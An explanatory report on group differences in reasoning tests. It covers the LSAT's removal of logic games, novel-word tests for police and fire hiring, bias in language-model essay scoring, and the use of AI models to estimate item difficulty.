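Two blind test takers argued that the LSAT's logic games put them at a disadvantage because they could not draw or use diagrams. In 2019 they reached a settlement with the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which makes the test. Not all blind candidates agreed with them, according to LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, but LSAC agreed to look for other ways to test deduction and to study how far its remaining sections already did so. It chose to replace the games with a second section of Logical Reasoning, which asks questions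 about short written arguments. The last games appeared in June 2024, and the new version began that August.

Before making the change, LSAC compared scores from 218,243 test sessions with and without the games. The average was 150.82 with them and 150.83 without. Most individual scores moved by a point or less, and the correlation with first-year law school grades changed by less than 0.01.

The two averages may be weak evidence, because LSAC's announcement does not explain how it converted scores on the version without games to its 120-to-180 scale. If it did so by aligning the two sets of scores, the averages would match largely because of the conversion. The figures for individual scores and for grades are better evidence that the other sections already captured most of what the games measured.

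The format could also have seriously harmed a small group, such as the people who brought the complaint, without noticeably changing the average. Suppose 500 of those 218,243 sessions belonged to candidates who each lost five points because they could not draw. Restoring those points would raise the overall average by 500 × 5 / 218,243, or about 0.01 of a point, which is the change LSAC found.

In *August 2024*, Susan Krinsky, LSAC's chief of staff, reported that scores on the first test without games, which 22,448 people took, were in line with those of earlier Augusts. First-time candidates averaged 0.04 of a point more than in August 2023. She wrote that LSAC's specialists had also checked the results by race, ethnicity and gender and found them "squarely within normal ranges", but she gave no figures for individual groups and cautioned that this was just one test.

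Removing logic games from the LSAT apparently did not noticeably narrow its ethnic or gender gaps, which suggests that the games were not a major cause of them. Similarly, when DeShon and colleagues rewrote abstract Wason problems in social terms, the gap between Black and White students stayed as wide as before.

A smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed, because the games were only one of three scored sections. If some group had scored 0.3 standard deviations lower on the games than on the other sections, replacing the games would have raised its overall scores by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, or about one LSAT point. That could be mistaken for the small variation that Krinsky describes as usual from one year to the next, especially since different people take the test each time. LSAT candidates also tend to practise the question types beforehand. The games may once have been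 unfamiliar to nearly all of them, but few would have seen one for the first time on test day, as Leila did with her arrow.

### Removing other formats and items

A year later, in 2025, the University Clinical Aptitude Test (UCAT), which British medical schools use, dropped a format for a different reason. It withdrew its Abstract Reasoning section, which used patterns of shapes. The organisers said that this section predicted university performance less well than the others and that it was easier to coach candidates for it. Over ten years, scores had risen while response times had fallen. They gave the time to other sections, including the one that contains syllogisms and logic puzzles. Candidates who have never seen those may still start behind, although the organisers offer free practice materials and warn against relying on commercial ones.

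Test makers can also keep a format and delete the individual items that produce the widest gaps. Bazian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prospects for reducing group mean differences on cognitive tests*, tried this on three sets of test data, removing various shares of the items that were hardest or showed the largest differences between groups. Because shorter tests are less reliable, the researchers adjusted the results to match a test of the original length. The gaps shrank modestly, and more so as they removed more items, but they concluded that this method could not come close to eliminating the gaps.

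If every item on a test uses the same unfamiliar notation, trimming the worst items leaves that notation in place. The result shows that a few bad items do not cause most of the gap on ordinary tests, but it can't rule out a penalty that all the items share.

### Invented words

The remaining remedy is to make a test equally unfamiliar to everyone. For example, an item might read, "A zorp is any blick that floats. Nothing heavy floats. Can a zorp be heavy?" The answer is no. No applicant already knows what a zorp is, so everyone has to learn the relationship from the text and then use it.

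Goldstein and colleagues studied a test of this kind in American police forces, fire departments and a federal agency. Many of its items mix real and invented words. Others require people to learn relationships between images or solve puzzles that work in unusual ways. Its designers wanted to limit time pressure, so they allowed about a minute per item, which was enough for most people in trials.

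Goldstein, Yusko and Scherbaum, three of the four people who wrote the paper, had a stake in the outcome because they were evaluating an approach they had developed. They had presented the Siena Reasoning Test at a conference in 2012 as a way of measuring intelligence with less adverse impact.

The paper contains six studies. A positive gap means that White people scored higher on average.

| Job | Gap between White and Black test takers (d) | Correlation with ratings |
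|---|---|---|
| Police officers, southern city | No data on race | 0.24 for job performance (112 people) |
| Police officers, midwestern city | 0.48 among staff | 0.25 for job performance (158) |
| Deputy sheriffs | 0.35 among staff, 0.41 among applicants | 0.27 for job performance (83), 0.49 for training (39) |
| Firefighters, midwestern city | 0.46 among applicants | 0.25 for job performance (153) |
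| Firefighters, southern city | 0.43 among applicants | 0.38 for training (123) |
| Law-enforcement analysts | 0.38 among staff | 0.25 for job performance (299) |

Pooling these gaps gave 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.45. That interval looks too narrow, since the largest single study, with more than 2,400 applicants, had an interval of 0.35 to 0.51, and a standard calculation from the total number of people gives roughly 0.37 to 0.47 for the pooled gap. Under either pooled interval, the gap is less than half of the 1.0 that researchers have traditionally reported for conventional tests.

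The correlations with job performance also compare well with those for older tests in policing. Goldstein and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which conventional intelligence tests correlated with police job ratings at only 0.12 and 0.08, and with training success at 0.13 and 0.30. Their own correlation with training success, 0.49, is based on just 39 deputies, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. They also had too few Black employees with performance ratings to check whether the test predicted equally well for Black and White staff.

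Most importantly, these applicants did not also take a conventional test, so the paper compares its gap of 0.42 with gaps among people who applied for other jobs. Cuppello and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 0.79 for occupational samples. If that is the right comparison, the new test roughly halves the gap, which is still a large reduction. If a conventional test would have produced a gap of only 0.6 among these applicants, the reduction would be even smaller.

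### McDaniel's objection

Michael McDaniel, a psychologist who worked on personnel selection and one of Bazian's co-authors, argued that tests like this narrow the gap because they measure general ability less well or less reliably. A test scored by coin tosses would show no gap between groups because it would measure nothing. IPAC (2018), an association for people who work in employee assessment, published slides from a conference talk in which the speaker took the same side and promised a mathematical proof that a cognitive test cannot combine high validity with low adverse impact.

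The reliability half of this argument is easier to check. Random error spreads out scores without moving the group averages, so the observed gap equals the gap on a perfectly reliable test times the square root of the reliability. For a 25-item version of the new test, Goldstein and colleagues report a reliability of 0.79 in a sample of 3,612 people, which would shrink a gap of 1.0 to 0.89. Shrinking it to 0.42 would require a reliability of about 0.18, but the lowest figure in any of the six studies was 0.72. Conventional tests also contain some random error, so the difference in gaps that reliability could produce between the old and new tests is even smaller.

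McDaniel's case therefore depends on the other half, that the test is a weak measure of general ability. If the gap comes entirely from general ability, as he would assume, then the gap on any test equals the gap in general ability times the test's correlation with general ability. If a conventional test has a correlation of 0.8 and a gap of 1.0, the underlying gap is 1.25. The new test would show a gap of 0.42 only if its own correlation were 0.42/1.25, or about 0.34.

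If two tests have only general ability in common, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with general ability. If the objection were right, this would be 0.8 × 0.34, or about 0.27. But in a sample of 196 employees, the new test correlated at 0.63 with the Wonderlic, a widely used hiring test, and at 0.64 with Raven's matrices. Both values are typical for two intelligence tests and more than twice 0.27.

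More generous assumptions help McDaniel's case, but not enough. Suppose the Wonderlic measured general ability perfectly, which no real test does. The new test's correlation with general ability would then be 0.63, and a gap of 1.0 on the Wonderlic would become 0.63 on the new test. A Wonderlic gap of 0.79 would become 0.50. To get as low as 0.43, we would also have to assume that the true correlation is 0.54, about the lowest value that is plausible given a sample of 196 people.

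The 196 people already had jobs, and employers tend to screen out low scorers, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers correlations. If the standard deviation among employees were 80% of that among applicants, a correlation of 0.63 would correspond to about 0.71 among all applicants. The new test would then be an even better measure of general ability, which would weaken the objection.

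But selection can also narrow gaps, which could make the new test look better than it is. Staff who have already passed a selection process differ less from one another than applicants do. This can't explain most of the result, because about nine in ten people in the pooled figure were applicants, and the gaps among applicants were between 0.41 and 0.46. But applicants aren't a random sample of the population either. They chose to apply to a police or fire department, and may have had to meet schooling requirements first. A conventional test might well have produced a gap below 1.0 among them.

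Weaker measurement probably explains some of the reduction, an unsuitable comparison may explain more, and something about the test itself may explain the rest. The job-performance results also fit poorly with McDaniel's view, since a poor measure of general ability should predict performance less well than a conventional test, unless it also measures something else that supervisors value. A police force could settle the dispute fairly cheaply by giving both tests to the same few thousand applicants and comparing the two gaps.

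### Whether novelty is the reason, and how long it lasts

Even if the smaller gap is real, unfamiliar content may not be the cause. Goldstein and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the type of item to the size of the gap. *Black-White Differences in Reading Comprehension*, a University of Maryland thesis, examined a reading test from the same family. The new test showed smaller gaps than a traditional one but, contrary to the thesis's prediction, the gaps were smaller on the parts that drew on prior knowledge than on the parts that didn't.

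The designers of Raven's matrices also hoped to reduce cultural differences, by using shapes instead of words, but the differences remained. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the test uses too narrow a range of items, or that it is now too well known to be new to many people.

Novel content may not be equally novel to everyone. Kroupin and colleagues, who compared schooled and unschooled children in Namibia and Angola, think that school trains people to handle arbitrary information, and a question about zorps is highly arbitrary. Second-language readers in particular may not realise that "blick" is made up, and could waste time trying to remember what it means. Clear instructions would help, but the six studies reported no results by first language.

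A new test also becomes familiar once thousands of people have taken it, because some will describe it online and companies will sell practice versions. Software can generate new nonsense words indefinitely, but this changes only the surface of the problem, and people who retake a test after surface changes often improve nearly as much as those who retake the original questions. To keep the test new, its makers would have to keep inventing different kinds of problem and try each one on people to find out how hard it is.

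## How machines score answers and where groups are scored differently

Leila's score of 12 out of 20 came from the simplest kind of machine scoring, in which software compares each answer with a stored list of correct ones. Other software scores written or spoken explanations by imitating human raters, and some hiring products estimate ability from a few minutes of game play.

### A fixed key

Software scores a multiple-choice test by giving one mark for each answer that matches the key and none for a wrong or blank answer, then adding up the marks. Two people who choose the same options always get the same total, whatever their accent, grammar or ethnicity.

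But the key preserves any disadvantage already in the items. Leila got her mark for item 4 but still ran out of time. If unfamiliar symbols lower a newcomer's expected score from 10 to 6, scoring with an accurate key will still give a 6. The key may also be based on only one of several sensible readings of a question, as in Scribner's house-tax problem.

### A model trained on human ratings

Answers in a person's own words need a different method. Human raters first score a few hundred or a few thousand answers with a rubric, a written guide to what earns each mark. Developers then fit a model that predicts those scores from the text, test it on answers it has not seen, and use it to score everyone else's answers. Software usually transcribes spoken answers before they are scored, so if it gets words wrong because of a speaker's accent, it could change the argument.

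Human raters are supposed to compare an answer directly with the rubric. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains that a machine is instead trained to use whichever features and weights best reproduce the human scores. Length, standard phrasing or a favourite technical term can therefore earn marks even if the rubric doesn't mention them. Developers can also skip this training and give a general-purpose language model the rubric and the answer. The model's existing tendencies then affect how it applies the rubric.

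Texas scores school reading tests this way. According to the Texas Education Agency, software scored about 6.5 million short answers in spring 2024 and sent 28% of them to human scorers, whose scores replaced the software's. The answers sent to people were a random tenth of the total, plus unusual answers and those for which the software's confidence ratings were lowest. Answers of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish got zero without human review. In a test of reasoning, that rule would fail people who had reasoned correctly, though it may be reasonable in a test of English.

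### One argument, two rubrics

Suppose Leila's firm replaces item 4 with an open question: "If the alarm sounds, the door locks. If the door locks, the guard gets a text. The guard got no text. Did the alarm sound? Explain." Leila writes, "No. If it had gone off, the door would have locked and the guard would have got a text, but he didn't." Another applicant writes "A → L, L → T, ¬T, so ¬L, so ¬A", where ¬ means "not", and adds "modus tollens", the Latin name for the rule used in the last two steps.

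| Rubric | One mark for each of these | Leila | Applicant with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation-minded | Right conclusion; premises in symbols; "the door did not lock" as a separate step; name of the rule | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning only | Right conclusion; use of both "if" statements; use of the missing text; no step that fails to follow | 4 | 4 |

Leila's argument is complete. She supposes that the alarm sounded, works out what would have happened, and points out that this didn't happen. Her answer loses three marks under the rubric that emphasizes notation because she used no symbols, didn't follow the expected proof, and didn't name the rule.

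A model trained on ratings from that rubric would probably learn to associate arrows and Latin terms with high marks. It could score other sound arguments in plain words too low and bad arguments in symbols too high. An applicant like Leila would then lose marks both because she reads the notation slowly and because she doesn't use it in her answers.

Nobody seems to have measured this second penalty in a hiring test, but some real rubrics give marks for form. In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, two language models graded 2,358 short answers by dental students. Grammar and language were worth 3 of the 12 marks, as much as accuracy, so a student who knew the dentistry but wrote poor English could lose a quarter of the marks.

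### How closely language models match human raters

Researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the actual differences between two sets of scores with those expected if somebody paired the scores at random:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference under random pairing)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one disagreement of two points counts as much as four disagreements of one point.

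Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30. They did not calculate an average because the studies reported their results too differently. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. Both are now old, so current models may well do better. But because the range is so wide, an employer would need agreement figures for its own questions and applicants.

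*GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found that GPT-4 ranked students' answers by quality as reliably as trained examiners, with no detectable bias towards longer answers. Agreement was slightly lower for awarding points.

### First language, ethnicity and dialect

The largest recent comparison by first language used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 480 other essays, then used it to score the 12,100. The model put 77.8% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters did, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, a measure of agreement) of 0.70.

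Within each band, however, writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish scored higher than those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap was 0.21 points out of 5 in the low band, 0.33 in the middle and 0.30 in the high band. Among essays that human raters had rated high, the model rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them, yet the model's scores shifted in opposite directions for the two groups.

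Gayed points out that the European writers may have been nearer the top of each band, which is plausible because far more of them reached the high band. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the shares in each band imply a real difference of roughly 0.1 points within the middle band and 0.2 within the high band. Random error in the human ratings could add about 0.1 to each, because the stronger group would have written more of the strong essays that raters underrated. On these rough figures, real differences could explain nearly all of the gap in the high band but not much more than half of it in the middle.

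Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o a rubric and three examples and had it score about 5,600 essays by American school students, 561 of them non-native speakers of English. Its QWK was 0.63. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's language background. When it guessed correctly, its scoring errors averaged 0.21 points more for non-native than for native writers on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, there was almost no difference. Gender made little difference either way.

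This doesn't prove that the model penalised people for being non-native speakers. An essay with obvious signs of a second language may be harder to score, and larger errors can include scores that are too high. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GPT-4 in which bias did not vary significantly by first language.

In a 2024 experiment, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, the American organisation that makes the TOEFL, had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 school essays. The Hechinger Report wrote that GPT-4o penalised Asian American students more than other groups. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reports that humans gave an average score of 3.7 overall and GPT-4o gave 2.8, a difference of 0.9 points. For Asian American students, the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a difference of 1.1 points.

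GPT-4o rarely gave top marks, which may explain part of the difference, because Asian American students wrote the best essays on average. FutureEd reports that humans gave 732 essays a perfect 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. But taking one point off 729 essays would lower the overall average by less than 0.06, and GPT-4o scored lower than humans across much more of the scale. Comparing only essays with the same human score would be a better test of ethnic bias.

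Evidence on dialect is indirect because neither of the two studies cited here had models score people's answers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models, and all six favored Standard American English when continuing African American English text. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered reasoning questions less accurately when the questions were in African American English. A sentence from the 2026 study, "But I ain't doing no dishes", suggests a risk for tests of logic. Its two negatives reinforce each other, but a scorer that applied formal logic would cancel them out and reverse the writer's meaning.

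Older scoring engines did not necessarily widen gaps between groups. In *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers to open-ended tasks* (2008), machine scoring narrowed ethnic differences very slightly, if it changed them at all. White and Asian students scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation above other students whether people or software marked the answers. Those results are now dated because language models work very differently.

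### The usual check

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) describes how to check a scoring model for group differences. For each group, the tester subtracts the average human score from the average machine score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores for all test takers. If humans gave a group an average of 3.0, the machine gave it 2.8 and the standard deviation is 1, the result is −0.2.

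The limits in this table are common in the testing industry. The first three come from *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), and the last comes from the ETS guidance.

| Check | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human (QWK) | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
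| Difference in averages for all test takers | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |
| Difference in averages for each group | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations |

Gayed's model just reaches the 0.70 minimum for agreement, which shows why testers need to examine groups separately. Testers also use judgement when they apply the limits. In a social studies test that ETS describes, the machine and human averages differed by 0.12 for one ethnic group on one question and by 0.145 for an ethnic group on another. The testers kept the first question because the group was small and they found no fairness problem in the wording. They dropped the second because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large and the machine's scoring of that question was poor overall.

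A difference of 0.15 is small, but it would lower the pass rate from 50% to 44% for a group whose average was exactly at the cut score. If the machine scores one group 0.14 too high and another 0.14 too low, both differences fall within the looser limit, but the gap between the groups grows by 0.28.

Scoring bias is hard to detect in small groups. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.75, the difference for a group of 30 has a standard error of about 0.13, so an unbiased scorer could easily exceed either limit by chance, and a biased one could stay within it.

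*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that testers typically carry out or publish only this comparison of averages. Under a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues, summarised in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025), testers would also check whether groups differ in how well human and machine scores correlate, how reliable the machine scores are, and how well the machine scores predict a second human rating or an outside measure.

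### When the raters share the bias

The check treats human scores as the standard. If raters and the machine had both given Leila's plain-language argument 1 out of 4, the difference would be zero. The same would be true for a whole group of applicants who had never studied logic and were scored this way. A machine that gave them the 4 they deserved would fail the check. ETS acknowledges that the method assumes human ratings, as a group, are not biased.

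Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that adding AI-written essays for under-represented ethnic groups to the training data can reduce the differences between machine and human scores. But this doesn't improve the scores where the human raters are wrong.

A better test is to change the answer and see whether the score changes. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) proposes adding 10 random typos to an essay, which should hardly affect a score for overall quality, and then 50, which should lower it. A developer could test notation the same way by writing several hundred arguments twice, once in words and once in symbols. If the symbolic versions score higher, the notation is raising the scores, regardless of what the human raters did.

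### Scores from game play

Some games still use a fixed answer key. In Criteria's *General Aptitude Mobile Evaluation (GAME)*, a hiring test, candidates answer 40 questions in each of three games, with six seconds per question. In one game, they decide whether two words have similar or different meanings, which could be hard for a second-language reader at that speed. Questions get slightly harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one, so the scores also depend on accurate estimates of question difficulty.

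The two games that Leutner and colleagues studied use a statistical model instead. For each game, the software records the highest level a player reached, the level they finished on, and how many levels they won, lost and played. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The most influential numbers were the final level in Numerosity, the arithmetic game, and the total number of levels played in Shapedance, the rotating-pattern game. Playing more levels of Shapedance went with a lower score, presumably because people who guessed quickly got through more levels and lost more of them.

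Groups can score differently because of anything that affects play, such as eyesight, a small screen or practice with similar games. The weights can also create differences. Leutner and colleagues set the weights using data from 565 paid volunteers and 3,044 job applicants. They tried to limit group differences by adding a penalty when they fitted the model. This favoured weights that predicted scores on conventional questions while keeping average scores close across age, gender and ethnic groups.

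They then scored another 3,107 job applicants, whose data they had not used in fitting the model.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 65% and 69% | 0.12 |
| Black and White applicants | 61% and 67% | 0.18 |
| Applicants aged 40 or over and younger applicants | 63% and 67% | 0.15 |

Only 49 of the applicants were 40 or older, so the age comparison is very uncertain. The ethnic gap is far smaller than the 0.79 that Cuppello and colleagues cite for conventional tests in occupational samples. Some of that reduction is expected because the measure overlaps only partly with conventional tests. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.79 would shrink to about 0.40 if the two measures shared only reasoning ability.

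The rest could come from the penalty or from the applicants, who were mostly recent graduates in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. None of them took a conventional test, so the two explanations cannot be separated. The penalty may have reduced the weight on manual speed, or on some real reasoning that happened to differ between groups. Data on job performance would help show which, but Leutner and colleagues had none.

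Some games can measure reasoning more closely than Numerosity and Shapedance do. Leutner and colleagues cite a study in which 12 short video games correlated at 0.93 with 11 conventional tests, although the method used to calculate that figure removes measurement error. Numerosity and Shapedance together take just over six minutes, and applicants would probably have to play for much longer to produce scores that match conventional tests more closely.

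A friendlier format might also help people who get nervous in tests. In a separate experiment with 85 volunteers, women reported more test anxiety than men beforehand but did not score significantly lower on four games. Men scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher, but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.6 in favour of men to 0.3 in favour of women.

The researchers excluded applicants who had asked for accommodations or an alternative assessment, so the study's pass rates probably leave out many of the disabled candidates who would find a timed game with moving shapes hardest.

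## Setting item difficulty from people and from AI models

Suppose Leila's firm changes its 20 items every month so that applicants can't share the answers. To treat 13 right answers in May the same as 13 in June, the firm has to know how hard each set is. Test makers usually find out by trying the items on people, and researchers have been testing whether AI models could be used instead.

### Trying the items on people

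The first step is to recruit people like those who will take the real test. For Leila's firm, that means graduates who want accountancy jobs, including some who have never studied logic. They should work under the real time limit, because an item that looks easy with five minutes to spare can be hard with thirty seconds left. High-stakes tests go through repeated trials with hundreds or thousands of people, according to Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*

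Software then fits the Rasch model to the table of right and wrong answers. The standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly 1/√(N × p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of people who answered and p is the share who got it right. If half of them got it right, the standard error is 0.1 logits with 400 people and about 0.37 with 30.

Next, the test maker checks whether the answers fit the model. Under the model, people one logit above an item's difficulty should get it right 73% of the time, and people one logit below it 27%. If the actual rates are 55% and 45%, the item barely separates strong reasoners from weak ones, and the wording or the answer key may be at fault.

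The new items also have to go on the same scale as the old ones. If zero is set at the average ability of each trial group, and the new group is 0.4 logits more able than the group that tried the original items, every new item will look 0.4 logits too easy. Test makers can detect this by including some old items in the trial. If those items average 0.4 logits below their known difficulties, adding 0.4 to the difficulty of every new item corrects the error.

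A large sample doesn't help if it consists of the wrong people. If the firm tried its items on 1,000 engineering students, it would get very precise difficulty estimates for people who already know what the arrow means.

### Why test makers want a shortcut

Human trials can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, as Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Take Out Your Calculators*. Each trial also shows secret items to people who may remember them. Makers of adaptive tests are particularly affected because they need a steady supply of new items and can't use one until its difficulty has been estimated.

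Simulated examinees are AI models that answer the items in place of people. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 15-item test to 100 of them, at a total cost of about one cent to $14, depending on the model. Sending secret items to an AI company creates a new risk of leaks, but test makers can run a downloadable model on computers they control. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used a university's own system because of the risk of leaks.

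### Asking a model how hard an item is

The simplest method is to show a model the item and ask how hard it is. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) prints the prompts from a study of the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. One prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 10. A longer one told the model to think of the average student and explained that 1 meant almost everyone had answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that the ten models in that study systematically underestimated the difficulty of the exam's 1,031 items.

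In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four sets of exam items and asked how difficult each item was. The correlation between the models' difficulty rankings and those from real test takers averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, but the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Averaging each model's ratings over several versions of the prompt raised the average correlation to 0.35.

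Comparing the difficulty of two items may be easier than rating one item alone. Xiong and colleagues asked six downloadable models which of two medical exam items would be harder for candidates. Each item appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and the models saw every pair in both orders. The researchers turned the results into a single scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Rasch model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge calls one item harder than another depends only on the difference between their scores.

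The best judge, Gemma 4, picked the harder item about 64% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the two items were furthest apart in difficulty. Combining comparisons with other signals, such as how confident models were in the right answer, gave rank correlations of 0.45 on items from the American medical licensing exam and 0.49 on items from the physician assistant exam. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, did almost as well just by rating items one at a time.

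That is a real improvement on the best system in a 2024 competition, which reached only 0.25 on the same licensing items. But the typical error on the physician assistants' exam was still about 1.0 logits, compared with 1.16 for a formula that used only surface features such as question length. If test takers' abilities have a standard deviation of about one logit, a rough calculation suggests that the models removed about as much uncertainty as trying each item on two people would.

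### Letting models take the test

Researchers can also have AI models answer the items, then fit the Rasch model to the answers as if people had given them. Li and colleagues did this with their 21 models.

| Items | Number | Average correlation for one model's ratings | Correlation for difficulties from 21 models' answers | Share of people's hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
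| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

The combined answers of 21 models predicted human difficulty no better than the ratings of an average model did. The last column helps explain why. When every test taker gets an item right, the Rasch model cannot distinguish a fairly easy item from an extremely easy one, so items that differ greatly in difficulty for people can get the same difficulty estimate.

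Twenty-one test takers is also a small sample. Even for an item that half of them get right, the standard error is about 0.44 logits. *RIDE* (2025), a study of maths problems, estimated difficulties from 11 models in a single family and found that these estimates correlated poorly with human ratings.

Säuberli and colleagues used a more sensitive measure than whether a model answered correctly. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option and treated it as the share of people who would choose that option. They tested 18 models on reading, history and economics items. The best correlations, between 0.32 and 0.56, came from reading items for intermediate learners of English. Results on the other items were weak and uneven, and on some history items for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident about the items that pupils found harder. The researchers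 had adjusted the models' confidence to match the human answers in the same data, which should have made the results look better. They still concluded that test makers should not use models as pilot participants without training them for the task.

### Models that act like weaker test takers

Strong models rarely fail, and test makers may not be able to change that by telling them to make mistakes. When Li and colleagues asked models to answer as students with a limited grasp of the subject, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o got 95.2% of the medical items right under normal instructions and 96.0% as a weak student. Developers train these models to give correct answers, and an instruction to play a role doesn't remove what a model has learned. However, the prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, so a fuller description might work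 better.

Acquaye and colleagues used 631 multiple-choice maths items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a representative sample of American pupils. They had each of ten downloadable models simulate a class of up to 300 pupils answering every item, and described the pupils using the assessment's own definitions of four skill levels. A full class had 75 pupils below basic level, 105 at basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced.

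Averaged over the three best models, the share of simulated pupils who got an item right correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Choosing the best models after seeing the results inflates these figures, but averaging all ten models still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. When the researchers asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would get an item right, the correlations were close to zero.

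Acquaye and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that models with weaker maths simulate pupils more realistically. Gemma 3 27B answered 83% of the items correctly by itself and simulated pupils well, with correlations above 0.70, while the much stronger Llama 3.3 70B did relatively poorly. But ability in maths can't be the only factor, because a smaller Llama model, which got 81% right, reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, and Qwen3 4B, which got 93% right, reached about 0.6.

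The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31% to 47% of items, while picking at random from three wrong options would match 33% of the time. A model could therefore estimate an item's difficulty quite well and still give a test maker little idea of what people misunderstood.

Giving the simulated pupils names associated with different genders and ethnic groups improved the results, for example from 0.62 to 0.72 in grade 4 for one model. The researchers couldn't tell whether the names helped by making the prompts more specific or by triggering stereotypes about who is good at maths. If stereotypes caused the improvement, an employer using this method could build them into its item difficulties.

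Zhou and colleagues went further in matching simulated people to real ones, using 536 middle-school students' answers to 15 fraction problems. They gave each simulated student a list showing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. Without these lists, Gemini 3.0 Flash, set to reason before answering, produced difficulties that had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real ones and a typical error of 6.3 logits. With random lists, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.3 logits. When the lists occurred in the same proportions as among the real students, the correlation was 0.90 and the error was 0.9 logits.

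The last result is a best case, because the researchers took the proportions from the same 536 students whose results they were trying to reproduce. The problems and answers are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even with the matched lists, some models did much worse, with errors of about three logits or more. The simulated students were also still too alike. The most varied group produced 133 different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students.

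This method would be hard to apply to Leila's problem. A student who can't borrow from a whole number will get certain subtractions wrong, but someone who has never seen an arrow may work out what it means, as Leila did, and lose two minutes instead of a mark. Whoever writes the prompt could specify that she reads arrows slowly, but would have to decide how slowly, so the simulation would mostly return the familiarity penalty they had assumed.

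### Notation that is hard for models

Some models have trouble with unfamiliar notation too. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained copies of a small language model, Flan-T5-large, to decide whether syllogisms were valid. Each copy learned from the same syllogisms in a different notation or mixture of notations, then judged 191 new ones. The accuracy figures below come from that experiment. The formal examples come from a companion study, which Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) published as *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*

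| Notation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Everyone who has flu has influenza | 90% |
| CLIF, a logic language that uses words | forall x (has(x, flu) implies has(x, influenza)) | 66% |
| First-order logic | ∀x (Has(x, flu) → Has(x, influenza)) | 61% |
| TFL+, an algebraic notation | −(+H0−+H0) | 59% |

Guessing would get about half of them right. The drop from English to first-order logic is about 1.7 logits. Familiarity probably explains much of it, since the model had seen far more English than logic before this training.

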